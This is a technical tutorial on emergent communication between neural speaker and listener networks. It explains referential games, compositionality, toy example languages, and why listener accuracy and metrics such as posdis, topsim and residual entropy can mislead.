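# Testing whether messages invented by neural speakers and listeners are compositional

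## Background: the game, the networks and four example languages

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which neural networks invent a language to solve a task together. The usual task is a guessing game. One network, the speaker, receives an object such as a red circle and sends a short string of symbols that initially have no meaning. A second network, the listener, reads the string and has to work out which object the speaker had. After enough rounds, the pair often succeeds almost every time, using a code that nobody designed.

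Researchers most often want to know whether the invented code is compositional, meaning that parts of a message stand for parts of the object, as "red" and "circle" do in English. In the opposite kind of code, only whole messages have meaning. A speaker and listener can win the game with either kind, so researchers have built a range of other tests to tell the two apart. Judging those tests requires some knowledge of the game, a definition of compositionality, and a few codes whose structure is known beforehand.

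### The game

The philosopher David Lewis described the game in *Convention* (1969) to defend the idea that meaning can rest on convention. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, retell his example of Paul Revere's lanterns. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British are coming but needs Revere to organise the defence, and Revere can see only the church tower. The sexton hangs one lantern if they are coming by land and two if by sea. His rule maps situations to signs, Revere's maps signs to actions, and neither can do better by changing his own rule alone. Two lanterns for land and one for sea would have worked just as well. According to Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lewis's point was that a signal's meaning is nothing more than the convention the pair settles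 into.

Lewis's players were rational and knew each other's aims. Brian Skyrms later showed that trial and error can produce the same conventions without either assumption, so the players can be neural networks. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes an early neural version. Both networks received two photographs, and the speaker was also told which one was the target. The speaker sent a single symbol, and the listener picked a photograph. Both earned 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, with no other feedback. Every pair reached 99 or 100 percent success. One of the two speaker designs did so with only two symbols, which roughly meant "living" and "not living", although the photographs showed 463 kinds of thing.

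Later studies often replace photographs with objects whose make-up the researcher controls. Each object has a few attributes (colour, shape), and each attribute takes one of several values (red, blue). In the game of Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, a round runs like this:

1. The speaker receives one object, as a list of zeros with a single 1 per attribute to mark its value.
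2. It sends a message of fixed length, made of symbols from a meaningless vocabulary.
3. The listener receives the message and a shuffled set of candidates, between 2 and 30 of them, one of which is the speaker's object.
4. The listener scores every candidate against the message and picks one. If the pick is right, both networks earn a reward.

This is a referential game. Many papers call the speaker the sender and the listener the receiver. The speaker here never sees the wrong candidates, so it cannot tailor its message to them.

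In a reconstruction game there are no candidates, and the listener has to name the value of every attribute from the message alone. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues chose this game in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) because the codes that emerge from referential games depend on the number and choice of wrong candidates. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) treats the two games as ends of one scale, where a referential game becomes a reconstruction game once the candidates include every possible object. At that point the listener does have to make the same distinctions in both games, but the training signal can still differ. In Denamganaï's formal definitions, the referential loss compares the target's score with the scores of the wrong candidates, while the reconstruction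 loss involves no other object. The listener in Chaabouni and colleagues' game also gets a separate correction for each attribute, which gives it much more information than a single right-or-wrong signal.

### Training through symbols

The speaker and listener are usually small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. At each position, the speaker computes a probability for every symbol in the vocabulary and draws one. Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. But a tiny change in a probability either leaves the drawn symbol the same or swaps it for a different one, so backpropagation can't calculate a slope for the listener's error with respect to the speaker's weights.

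One way around this is reward-based learning, usually with the REINFORCE algorithm. The speaker draws a message m for object x, the pair plays the round, and the algorithm shifts the speaker's weights in the direction R · ∇ log p(m | x), where R is the reward. This makes rewarded messages more likely. The method doesn't need gradients to pass through the symbols, but its estimate is noisy, because a vocabulary of V symbols and a length of L allow V^L messages and the speaker tries only a few of them. Researchers therefore subtract a running average from the reward, so that a message becomes more likely only when it earns more than the average, and add a bonus that keeps the speaker trying different messages. Chaabouni and colleagues train the speaker this way and the listener by backpropagation.

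The alternative, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the draw with a blend of symbols. It adds random noise g_k to the log-probability of each symbol k and gives that symbol the weight

w_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_i exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ).

At a low temperature τ, nearly all the weight falls on one symbol, but the formula still has a slope. Havrylov and Titov (2017) noted in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* that a blend of real numbers can carry far more information than a single symbol, and their pairs lost up to 20 percent of their success when single symbols replaced the blend at test time. They therefore used the "straight-through" version, which sends only the winning symbol to the listener and uses the blend only to compute the speaker's correction. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates to converge in their game, although it did better when messages were only one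 symbol long.

Neither method rewards compositional structure, because the reward depends on the listener's answer and any code that leads to right answers receives it in full. If a compositional code does appear, it must have another cause, for instance that the networks learn such codes more easily.

### Why start from scratch

Large language models already use compositional languages, and they can play these games. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of them treated a fictional alien patient. One agent saw the symptoms, the other knew the remedies, and every character they sent used up time. When time was short and the agents could confer between rounds, strong models drifted from English into terse codes that people could not understand. The codes were compositional, and the agents could build and read forms that had never come up before.

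This is weak evidence about where compositional structure comes from, because the models had been trained on enormous amounts of compositional text and could discuss their conventions before using them. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) raises the same objection to language-model agents in general, since any structure they show may come entirely from the training corpus rather than the task. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, a survey by Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), gives this as its main reason for using untrained networks. These networks have had no exposure to a compositional language, so researchers can see which pressures produce one.

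Anand and colleagues kept the weights of two language models fixed and had an optimiser rewrite their prompts. In successful runs, the prompts ended up containing the code in plain words. Networks trained from scratch leave no such description, so tests have to recover their code from the weights and messages.

Other motives are more practical. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) is about producing invented text from which models can transfer to human languages. The experiments also need little computing power. According to Bailey and colleagues, most of the interesting recent results came from models with fewer than 6 million parameters, which run on a desktop computer. But they concede that findings from tiny networks and very simple objects may not hold for larger networks.

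### What "compositional" means

The usual definition of compositionality is Frege's principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states roughly that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" can therefore understand "Mary loves John" on first hearing.

Linguists apply this principle to languages whose words and grammar they already know. In an invented code, nobody knows the units, and the principle doesn't define them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* gives the example of "a lot of", which an analyst may break up or treat as one fixed piece. A symbol in a message might work like a word, or like a letter that means nothing until it joins others. Nobody knows the meanings either. Researchers generally assume that messages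 describe colour and shape because they built the objects from those attributes, but the networks may divide the objects up differently.

Taken literally, the definition is also too broad. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, call it "so general as to be vacuous" for this purpose. If every object has its own message, one can always write a table that assigns a meaning to each sequence of symbols and call the table a rule of combination. They instead use what they call naïve compositionality, in which each symbol refers to exactly one element of the object, regardless of the symbols around it. This is narrower than compositionality in human language, where a "former president" is not someone who is both former and a president, but it fits objects that are only lists of attribute values.

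Planer and Godfrey-Smith would add a condition about the listener. Suppose every message is a string of a's and b's, and the listener responds only to the ratio between them. Anyone can analyse the order of the letters, but it plays no part in the communication. On their view, structure counts only if it affects how the speaker and listener produce and interpret signs, and a study of the messages alone cannot establish that.

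### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the tests rest on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain one is about something before seeing it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If the first position of a message holds the symbol x half the time, and y and z a quarter of the time each, its entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. A position that always holds the same symbol has zero entropy.

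Mutual information measures how far knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Now suppose half the objects are red and half are blue, and the speaker uses x for every red object and y or z, equally often, for the blue ones. Knowing that an object is red determines the symbol, while knowing that it is blue leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, between y and z. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The symbol's entropy is 1.5 bits, so the symbol and the colour share 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, which is enough to identify the colour completely. The other 0.5 bits come from the choice between y and z, which might encode another attribute or might just be synonymy.

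### Four small languages

The four example languages describe 25 objects, each with two attributes, a and b, that take values from 0 to 4. A message has two positions, each filled by one of five symbols, written 0 to 4, so there are also 25 possible messages. In the slot language, the speaker sends (a, b). In the modular language, it sends (a − b, a + b), counting modulo 5, so that 5 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 4. In the repeating language, it sends (a, a). The arbitrary language pairs objects and messages at random, and the messages shown for it below come from one such pairing.

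| Language | Object (2, 3) | Object (2, 4) | Object (4, 3) | Different messages | Bits about a in the first symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | 2 3 | 2 4 | 4 3 | 25 | 2.32 |
| Modular | 4 0 | 3 1 | 1 2 | 25 | 0 |
| Repeating | 2 2 | 2 2 | 4 4 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Arbitrary | 1 4 | 3 0 | 1 1 | 25 | 0.61 on average |

The slot language is naïvely compositional. Its first symbol gives all of a, which is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and nothing about b.

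The modular language is the "entangled" language of Kharitonov and Baroni, with 5 values per attribute instead of their 31. No two objects share a message, because a and b can be recovered from the message's two symbols, m₁ and m₂. Modulo 5, m₁ + m₂ = 2a and m₂ − m₁ = 2b. Multiplying by 3 undoes the doubling, because 3 · 2 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5. So a = 3(m₁ + m₂) and b = 3(m₂ − m₁). For example, the message 4 0 gives a = 12, which is 2 modulo 5, and b = −12, which is 3, so the object is (2, 3). The doubling can be undone with any odd number of values, but not with an even number. Modulo 4, for example, the objects (0, 0) and (2, 2) would both get the message 0 0.

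In the modular language, neither symbol alone gives any information about a or about b. If m₁ is 4, for example, every value of a is still equally likely, since some value of b fits each one. The two symbols together determine both a and b. The code is still structured, because it becomes a slot language if we describe the same objects by the difference and sum of a and b, modulo 5. Whether the language is compositional therefore depends on how we describe the objects.

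The repeating language is regular but loses half the content. Both symbols stand for a, so five different objects share each message. In a reconstruction game, a listener that has learned this code perfectly must guess b, and it identifies the whole object correctly one time in five. In a referential game with a single wrong candidate drawn at random, the same listener is right about 92 percent of the time, because it has to guess only when the wrong candidate has the same a as the target, which is true of just 4 of the 24 other objects.

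The arbitrary language keeps the symbols and positions of the slot language but removes the rule. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe the same operation on binary numerals, where shuffling which numeral stands for which number keeps the parts but removes the syntax. The arbitrary language's 0.61 bits are due to chance. With only 25 objects, a random pairing will usually link some symbols with some values slightly more often than others, so each symbol of the arbitrary language will usually seem to carry more information about *a* than a symbol of the modular language does.

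Codes like the slot language are very rare. A counting formula from Ren and colleagues gives 28,800 of them for this world (either order of the attributes, any naming of the values), out of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ one-to-one codes. They call all the rest "holistic". That category includes the modular language, which takes one line to write down, as well as codes that can only be described by listing all 25 pairs.

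## What the listener's accuracy measures

The most obvious test of a code is how often the listener identifies the right object. Accuracy can mean three things, each with its own chance level, and we can learn little about the code's structure even from a perfect score.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Accuracy per attribute is the share of attribute values that the listener names correctly. If an attribute has v equally common values, random guessing gets 1/v of them right, which is 20 percent for the four example languages. Accuracy on the whole object is the share of messages for which the listener names every value correctly. With k such attributes, chance accuracy falls to 1/v^k, or 4 percent for the example languages. The gap between the two measures grows with the number of attributes. A listener that names each of six attributes correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors,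 gets only 53 percent of whole objects right.

Referential games measure how often the listener picks the target from N candidates, where blind guessing succeeds 1/N of the time. Suppose the speaker would send D different messages for the N candidates in a round. The listener can pick only one candidate per message, so it can be right for at most D of the N possible targets. Its best possible accuracy is therefore the average of D/N over all rounds. With few candidates, two of them rarely share a message, so this average stays close to 1 even for a crude code.

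The game in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) has 8 colours, 4 shapes and 5 randomly chosen candidates, so a listener that guessed would be right 20 percent of the time. If the messages gave only the colour, a listener could still pick the right candidate 82 percent of the time, but could name the whole object correctly only 25 percent of the time.

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022) measured this effect in trained networks in *Emergent Quantized Communication*. Their world had 10,000 objects, and one of their speakers could send only a single symbol out of 100. It used 58 different messages for 1,000 test objects. With the same code throughout, its listener picked the right object 92.6 percent of the time from 2 candidates, 62.8 percent from 10, 17.9 percent from 100 and 0.8 percent from all 10,000. No listener could have averaged more than 1 percent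 in the last case, because there were only 100 possible messages for 10,000 objects.

The number of candidates used in training also affects accuracy. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained one pair of networks with a single wrong candidate and another with 127, then tested both on photographs from new categories. When tested with 2 candidates, the first pair scored 87.2 percent and the second 99.4 percent. With 128 candidates, they scored 7.4 and 72 percent, respectively.

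Wrong candidates can also be too easy to rule out. According to *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), researchers usually draw them uniformly, so a goat is as likely to appear next to an eggplant as next to a sheep. With one wrong candidate, the listener of the repeating language, which conveys only a, scores 100 percent if that candidate always differs from the target in a, and 50 percent if it never does. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) sorts referential games into four levels of difficulty by how similar the wrong candidates are to the target. Accuracy in a referential game is hard to interpret without knowing both N and the rule for choosing candidates.

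### Why any one-to-one code will do

Even perfect accuracy on whole objects does not show how the code works. A listener flexible enough to attach any object to any message can learn any code in which no two objects share a message, by storing the code as a table. Ordinary networks have enough capacity to do this on typical training sets. In *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022), listeners scored above 99 percent on 4,000 training objects, although the codes they had to learn showed little structure.

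If a working code is reshuffled so that each object gets a message that used to belong to another object, there are still as many messages as objects, and a listener can learn the new table just as well. Suppose the original speaker sends S(x) for object x and the listener's rule L recovers it, so L(S(x)) = x. After a reshuffling π, the speaker sends S(π(x)), and a listener that answers message m with π⁻¹(L(m)) is always right. But almost any reshuffling of the slot language destroys its structure, because codes with that structure are so rare.

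The listener can reach the same accuracy on training objects whether or not the messages are compositional, so high training accuracy isn't evidence of compositionality. It shows that information about the objects reached the listener, but not how the messages arranged that information.

The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, that a listener can reach with each of the four example languages. Wrong candidates are random.

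| Language | Attribute a | Attribute b | Whole object | Among 2 candidates | Among 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Modular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Arbitrary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeating | 100 | 20 | 20 | 92 | 71 |
| Blind guessing | 20 | 20 | 4 | 50 | 20 |

Only the repeating language falls short, although it is far more regular than the arbitrary language, which gets a perfect score.

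Accuracy does put a floor under the amount of information that got through. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a listener that has to name one of n equally likely objects and errs with probability e must have received at least

log₂ n − h(e) − e · log₂(n − 1) bits,

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For 25 objects, perfect accuracy requires the full 4.64 bits, and 90 percent accuracy requires at least 3.7.

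Accuracy also doesn't show how the listener interprets a message. *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (2025) describes an experiment in which listeners grouped the symbols of a message at random before interpreting them and still reached high accuracy. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that listeners in standard models don't interpret messages part by part, even when the speaker's messages are compositional.

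The reshuffling argument applies only to the objects in training, because a stored table has no entry for a held-out combination. It also establishes only which codes a speaker and listener could use. Training might produce structured codes much more easily than arbitrary ones, in which case a high score would be indirect evidence of structure.

### Perfect scores with three different codes

An early set of experiments counts against that hope. By 2017, several groups had reported that networks invented interpretable and often compositional languages just by learning to succeed at a task. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave a pair of networks the same task under three sets of restrictions and then examined the codes the networks invented.

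Their game, Task & Talk, has 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles (such as dotted or filled). One network, the answerer, sees the object. The other, the questioner, sees only a task, such as "colour, then shape". The questioner sends one symbol and receives one in reply, and this exchange happens twice. The questioner then names two values, and both networks earn 1 point if both values are right and lose 10 otherwise. Blind guessing would succeed one time in 16. The answerer is the speaker of earlier examples, and the questioner is a listener that can also send queries.

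At first, each network had 64 symbols. The answerer's replies mostly did not depend on the questions. It used different pairs of symbols for each object. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle, and neither 14 nor 31 meant anything alone.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to 3 symbols for the questioner and 12 for the answerer, exactly enough for one per attribute and one per value. But the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and the answerer used its two replies together to pick out one of the 16 possible pairs of values. The second reply had no meaning without the first, and the same symbol stood for different values in different tasks.

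Finally, they left the answerer with 4 symbols and erased its memory between rounds. It could no longer spread one meaning over two replies, because by the second question it had no record of the first. Each question then came to stand for one attribute, and each reply for one value of that attribute. For example, when the question was about colour, the reply "1" always meant blue.

All three pairs scored 100 percent on the training objects. They differed only on held-out objects, where they scored 25.6, 38.5 and 74.4 percent respectively. So a pair can easily reach a perfect training score without a compositional code, even when the vocabulary seems suited to one.

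The experiments show less clearly what produces a compositional code. The last version of the game changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so either change might have been enough. The held-out set was also small, with only about 13 of the 64 objects. Bailey and colleagues conclude from a decade of later work that compositional codes clearly require a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings. The code with 12 symbols for 64 objects suggests that a smaller vocabulary isn't sufficient.

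### Success without the expected concepts

In Task & Talk, the researchers knew which attributes the messages had to convey. When the inputs are photographs, however, the speaker and listener can succeed by using properties that nobody anticipated.

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, in which both networks see the same two pictures. The networks receive each picture as a list of numbers from an existing image-recognition network, which already gives similar numbers to pictures of the same kind of thing. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the speaker and listener to preserve these similarities. To check, they calculated how similar each pair of pictures was in the input, in the speaker's internal representation and in the listener's, then computed the rank correlations between the three sets of similarities.

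In the 96 of 100 runs that succeeded, the speaker's and listener's similarities between pictures had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those in the input. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 for the speaker, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.94 for the speaker. The two networks' representations had become alike but less related to the concepts in the pictures.

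Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. The pair still succeeded 95 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent. A pair trained on a harder version of the game, in which the speaker and listener saw different pictures of the same two concepts, scored 87 percent on noise. When they swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99 percent of the time. This suggests that a symbol expressed a comparison, something like "the one with more of this feature", rather than a fixed property of the target.

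Success on noise shows that these codes *can* work without concepts, but they may still have conveyed something about concepts when the inputs were photographs. In the harder version, the speaker's and listener's pictures had little in common except the concept, yet the pair scored 83 percent on new photographs, so the messages must have conveyed something related to the concept.

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that when both networks see exactly the same picture, they can win more easily by matching low-level details, perhaps even single pixels. The speaker can encode these details in its message, and the listener can look for the candidate that matches.

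Dessì and colleagues tried to block this strategy by cropping, recolouring and blurring the target differently for each network during training. They repeated the noise test with 128 candidates, where chance is 0.8 percent. A pair trained on identical pictures scored 92.8 percent on photographs and 84.7 percent on noise, and its symbols had no significant relation to the categories of the photographs. A pair trained on altered pictures scored 82.2 percent on photographs and fell to chance on noise, but its symbols were related to the categories. Choosing between the pairs by their accuracy on photographs would therefore favour the less meaningful code.

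### Optimal codes that group unlike objects

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that a code can be optimal for a referential game even if the objects that share a message have nothing in common, so the results above need not be accidents of training.

They treat objects as points in a space and call a code semantically consistent if two objects with the same message are, on average, closer together than two random objects. This is equivalent to

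E[Var(X | message)] < Var(X),

which means that the objects vary less within a message than they do overall.

The proof begins with the best possible listener for a given speaker. This listener rules out every candidate for which the speaker would have sent a different message and divides its probability evenly among the rest. If c candidates remain, including the target, the loss for that round is log c. The average loss therefore depends only on how often the speaker uses each message. With one wrong candidate, for instance, the best speaker minimises Σ P(m)², where P(m) is the frequency of message m. Any speaker that uses all available messages equally often is optimal, even if the objects that share a message are grouped at random.

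Ben Zion and colleagues give a counterexample with six messages for the numbers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6. A speaker uses one message for 1 and −1, a second for 2 and −2, and so on. This strategy is optimal, yet numbers that share a message are no closer together, on average, than randomly chosen ones.

The result is different when the listener must produce a point and the loss is that point's squared distance from the target. The listener's best answer is then the average of all objects that share the message. If 3 and −3 share a message, the average is 0, which is far from both, and the mean squared error over the whole code is about 15.2. Grouping neighbours instead, such as 3 with 4, reduces the error to 0.25. In general, the best speaker for this game minimises the variance within messages, so its code is semantically consistent whenever the speaker can produce a consistent code.

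The proof assumes that the listener can compute any function, that the wrong candidates are independent random draws, and that distance between objects reflects difference in meaning. Semantic consistency also can't serve as a test of compositionality, because it is trivial unless there are fewer messages than objects. If every object has its own message, there is no variance within messages, so the slot, modular and arbitrary languages are all semantically consistent.

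Reconstruction, as Ben Zion and colleagues define it, also differs from the game of Chaabouni and colleagues, in which the listener predicts attribute values and the loss involves no distances. If such a listener can assign any probabilities to whole objects, its loss does not favour consistent codes. For example, the repeating language and a code that sends a − b, modulo 5, in both positions each divide the 25 objects into five groups of five, so both leave this listener with 2.32 bits of uncertainty. But the listener in Chaabouni and colleagues' game predicts each attribute separately. With the repeating language its loss is still 2.32 bits, because the message identifies a and leaves only b uncertain. With the other code, every value of a and every value of b remains equally likely, so its loss is 4.64 bits. Predicting attributes separately therefore favours codes that convey whole attributes,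 even though the loss involves no distances.

Ben Zion and colleagues also trained networks on images of coloured shapes. Choosing among 41 candidates, pairs trained on the referential game were right 62 percent of the time, and pairs trained on the distance-based game 32 percent. But the referential pairs scored lower on topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects get similar messages, with 0.09 compared with 0.34. The variance among images that shared a message was 18 percent lower than in a random regrouping for the referential pairs, and 48 percent lower for the distance-based pairs. So the referential game produced somewhat consistent codes, although the theorem shows that it didn't have to. The distance-based game doesn't always lead to lower accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, its pairs were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the referential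 pairs.

### Ambiguous messages and poor listeners

Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because either network might be the cause. The speaker may send the same message for different objects, or the listener may misread clear messages. Rita and colleagues showed how to separate these two causes.

In their game the listener gives each object x a probability ρ(x | m) after it reads message m, and the loss is the average of −log ρ(x | m). For any speaker there is a best possible listener, ρ*, which follows Bayes' rule and gives each object its true probability in light of the message. Since −log ρ = −log ρ* + log(ρ*/ρ), averaging over objects and messages gives

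loss = H(X | M) + E[KL(ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m))].

The information term, H(X | M), is the uncertainty about the object that remains even for a perfect listener, so it depends only on the speaker. The rest is the co-adaptation term, which measures how far the actual listener is from the best one. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

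Suppose the speaker sends the same message for all 25 objects of the example world, and the listener rightly treats every object as equally likely. The loss is 4.64 bits, all of it in the information term. If the speaker instead uses the slot language, but the listener is untrained and still treats every object as equally likely, the loss is the same but falls entirely in the co-adaptation term.

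The information term is zero for the slot, modular and arbitrary languages, so it can't favour one over another. If the loss itself favours structure, it must do so through the co-adaptation term, which is lower when an imperfect listener can easily interpret the speaker's messages.

Rita and colleagues tested this in a world of one million objects, with six attributes of ten values each. The networks trained on 4,000 of them. To estimate the information term, the researchers froze the pair and trained a new listener on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The information term soon fell to almost zero, both for the training objects and for the world as a whole. The co-adaptation term kept falling for training objects but rose for new ones, which means the original listeners were misreading messages that described the new objects unambiguously.

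An overfitted listener also made the speaker's code worse. In one variant, Rita and colleagues replaced the listener with an untrained one after every update to the speaker, and stopped training each replacement before it began to overfit. Accuracy per attribute on new objects rose from 58 to 95 percent, where chance is 10 percent. If errors on the six attributes were independent, accuracy on whole objects would have risen from about 4 to 74 percent. The researchers measured per-attribute accuracy in both cases with a separate listener kept from overfitting, so the gain reflects an improvement in the code, not just in the listener. Topographic similarity also rose, from 0.22 to 0.39.

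Training accuracy barely reflected this difference. When each replacement listener trained for between 50 and 250 steps, accuracy was nearly perfect on both training and new objects. With more than 250 steps, training accuracy reached its maximum while accuracy on new objects collapsed. But the speaker still needed some pressure from the listener, since accuracy on new objects fell by 15 points when Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation term from the speaker's loss.

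Bailey and colleagues now count resetting or regularising the listener among the effective ways to make codes more compositional, perhaps because it favours codes a listener can learn quickly. The evidence is weaker for photographs, where Rita and colleagues' method again improved accuracy on new pictures, but without an accompanying rise in topographic similarity.

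## Positional disentanglement and related scores

A listener can score perfectly with almost any code, so researchers also examine the messages. They list every object with the speaker's message for it, then calculate how closely the parts of the messages correspond to the attributes of the objects, without using the listener.

For years the standard score of this kind was topographic similarity (topsim). Chaabouni and colleagues added two that measure more specific kinds of structure, positional disentanglement (posdis) and bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis). Both are still in use. *CtD* (2026), for example, reports them among five measures of compositionality.

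### How posdis works

In "yellow triangle", the first word gives only the colour and the second only the shape. Posdis measures how far the positions of an invented message divide the work in this way:

posdis = (1/L) Σ_j [I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j).

Here L is the number of positions and s_j is the symbol in position j. For each position, a₁ is the attribute that shares the most information with the symbol, and a₂ is the runner-up. The calculation has four steps:

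1. For each position, compute the mutual information between its symbol and every attribute.
2. Subtract the second-highest value from the highest.
3. Divide this gap by the position's entropy, which is the largest gap possible.
4. Average over all positions, leaving out any that always hold the same symbol.

In the slot language, which sends (a, b), the first symbol has 2.32 bits of information about a and none about b. Its entropy is also 2.32 bits, so the first position scores (2.32 − 0)/2.32 = 1. The second symbol encodes b in the same way, so its position also scores 1, and posdis is 1.

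In the modular language, which sends (a − b, a + b), neither symbol alone gives any information about a or b. Both positions score (0 − 0)/2.32 = 0, so posdis is 0, even though the two symbols together identify every object.

In the repeating language, which sends (a, a), each symbol carries 2.32 bits of information about a and none about b. Both positions score 1, so posdis is 1 even though the messages omit b. The formula has no term for an attribute that no position conveys.

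If posdis is exactly 1, every position that varies depends on a single attribute, because the gap can equal the entropy only if one attribute completely determines the symbol and no other attribute gives any information about it. Suppose also that no two objects share a message and that the objects include every combination of values. Then two objects that differ only in colour must differ in the positions that depend on colour, so those positions are enough to identify the colour. Perfect posdis and perfect accuracy on whole objects together prove that the message consists of independent parts, although neither does so alone.

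This proof holds only for a posdis of 1, which trained networks seldom reach. In the setting that Chaabouni and colleagues studied most closely, the highest posdis among the most successful pairs was 0.72.

### Why random codes score above zero

The arbitrary language has no structure, yet it scores slightly higher on posdis than the modular language, which follows a simple rule. Each symbol in the arbitrary language has, by chance, an average of 0.61 bits of information about each attribute. The amount varies from one symbol-attribute pairing to the next, and posdis always subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, so the gap is never negative. It averages about 0.17 bits, which gives a posdis of about 0.07.

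This effect shrinks quickly in larger worlds. With two attributes of 100 values each, and messages for all 10,000 objects, each position in a random code still carries about 0.8 bits of information about each attribute by chance. But the amounts for the two attributes are almost identical, so posdis is about 0.001. Researchers can check how much of a score is due to chance by shuffling the messages among the objects many times and recomputing the score each time. Adjusted mutual information, another measure in *CtD*, already corrects for chance.

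### Bosdis, topsim and residual entropy

Posdis assumes that messages have a fixed length and that positions matter, so *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025), which also divides messages into word-like pieces, applies posdis only to the individual characters. But a language can also be compositional without a fixed order, as in English, where "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

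**Bosdis** is for codes of that kind. It replaces the symbol in position j with n_j, the number of times that symbol j occurs anywhere in the message:

bosdis = (1/V) Σ_j [I(n_j; a₁) − I(n_j; a₂)] / H(n_j),

where V is the number of symbols. The score assumes that each symbol belongs to one attribute wherever it appears. The slot language breaks this rule because it uses the symbols 0 to 4 for both attributes. The objects (2, 3) and (3, 2) get the messages 2 3 and 3 2, which contain the same symbols. Knowing how often 2 occurs gives as much information about a as about b, so every gap is zero and so is bosdis. If the second position used the symbols 5 to 9 instead, bosdis would be 1. That change is only a relabelling, and posdis would stay at 1 throughout.

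**Topsim** compares whole messages. It is the rank correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the distance between two objects and the distance between their messages. Chaabouni and colleagues measure the distance between objects by the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between messages by the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A high topsim means that similar objects tend to get similar messages. The score doesn't require any symbol or position to have its own meaning, but it depends on both distance measures being appropriate.

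The slot language has a topsim of 1, because changing one attribute changes one symbol and changing both changes two. The modular language scores −0.5, because more similar objects have less similar messages on average. Changing either attribute alone changes both a − b and a + b, so objects that share an attribute never share a symbol. Objects that share neither attribute sometimes do, such as (2, 3) and (3, 4), which get the messages 4 0 and 4 2.

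**Residual entropy** comes from Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*. It divides the positions of a message into groups, one per attribute, and measures how uncertain each attribute remains once its own group of symbols is known. For a division p of the positions into groups p₁, …, p_N, it is

re(p) = (1/N) Σ_i H(C_i | z[p_i]) / H(C_i),

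where N is the number of attributes, C_i is attribute i and z[p_i] are the symbols in its group. The final score is the lowest value over all possible divisions. Here 0 is the best result and 1 the worst.

Unlike posdis, this score averages over attributes, so a missing attribute lowers the score. The repeating language scores 0.5 because one position identifies a and nothing identifies b. The modular language scores 1 if each attribute must have its own position. It scores 0.5 if an attribute may be left with no positions, because both symbols can then be assigned to a. The table uses the first rule, and its values for the arbitrary language are approximate averages over random pairings.

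| Language | Posdis | Bosdis | Topsim | Residual entropy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Modular | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Repeating | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Arbitrary | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Resnick and colleagues measured residual entropy for binary messages about objects with six attributes of ten values each. Twenty symbols are enough to give each of the million objects its own message, but a code with a separate group of symbols for each attribute needs 24, because it takes four binary symbols to distinguish ten values. Residual entropy reached 0 only when messages had at least 24 symbols, as it should.

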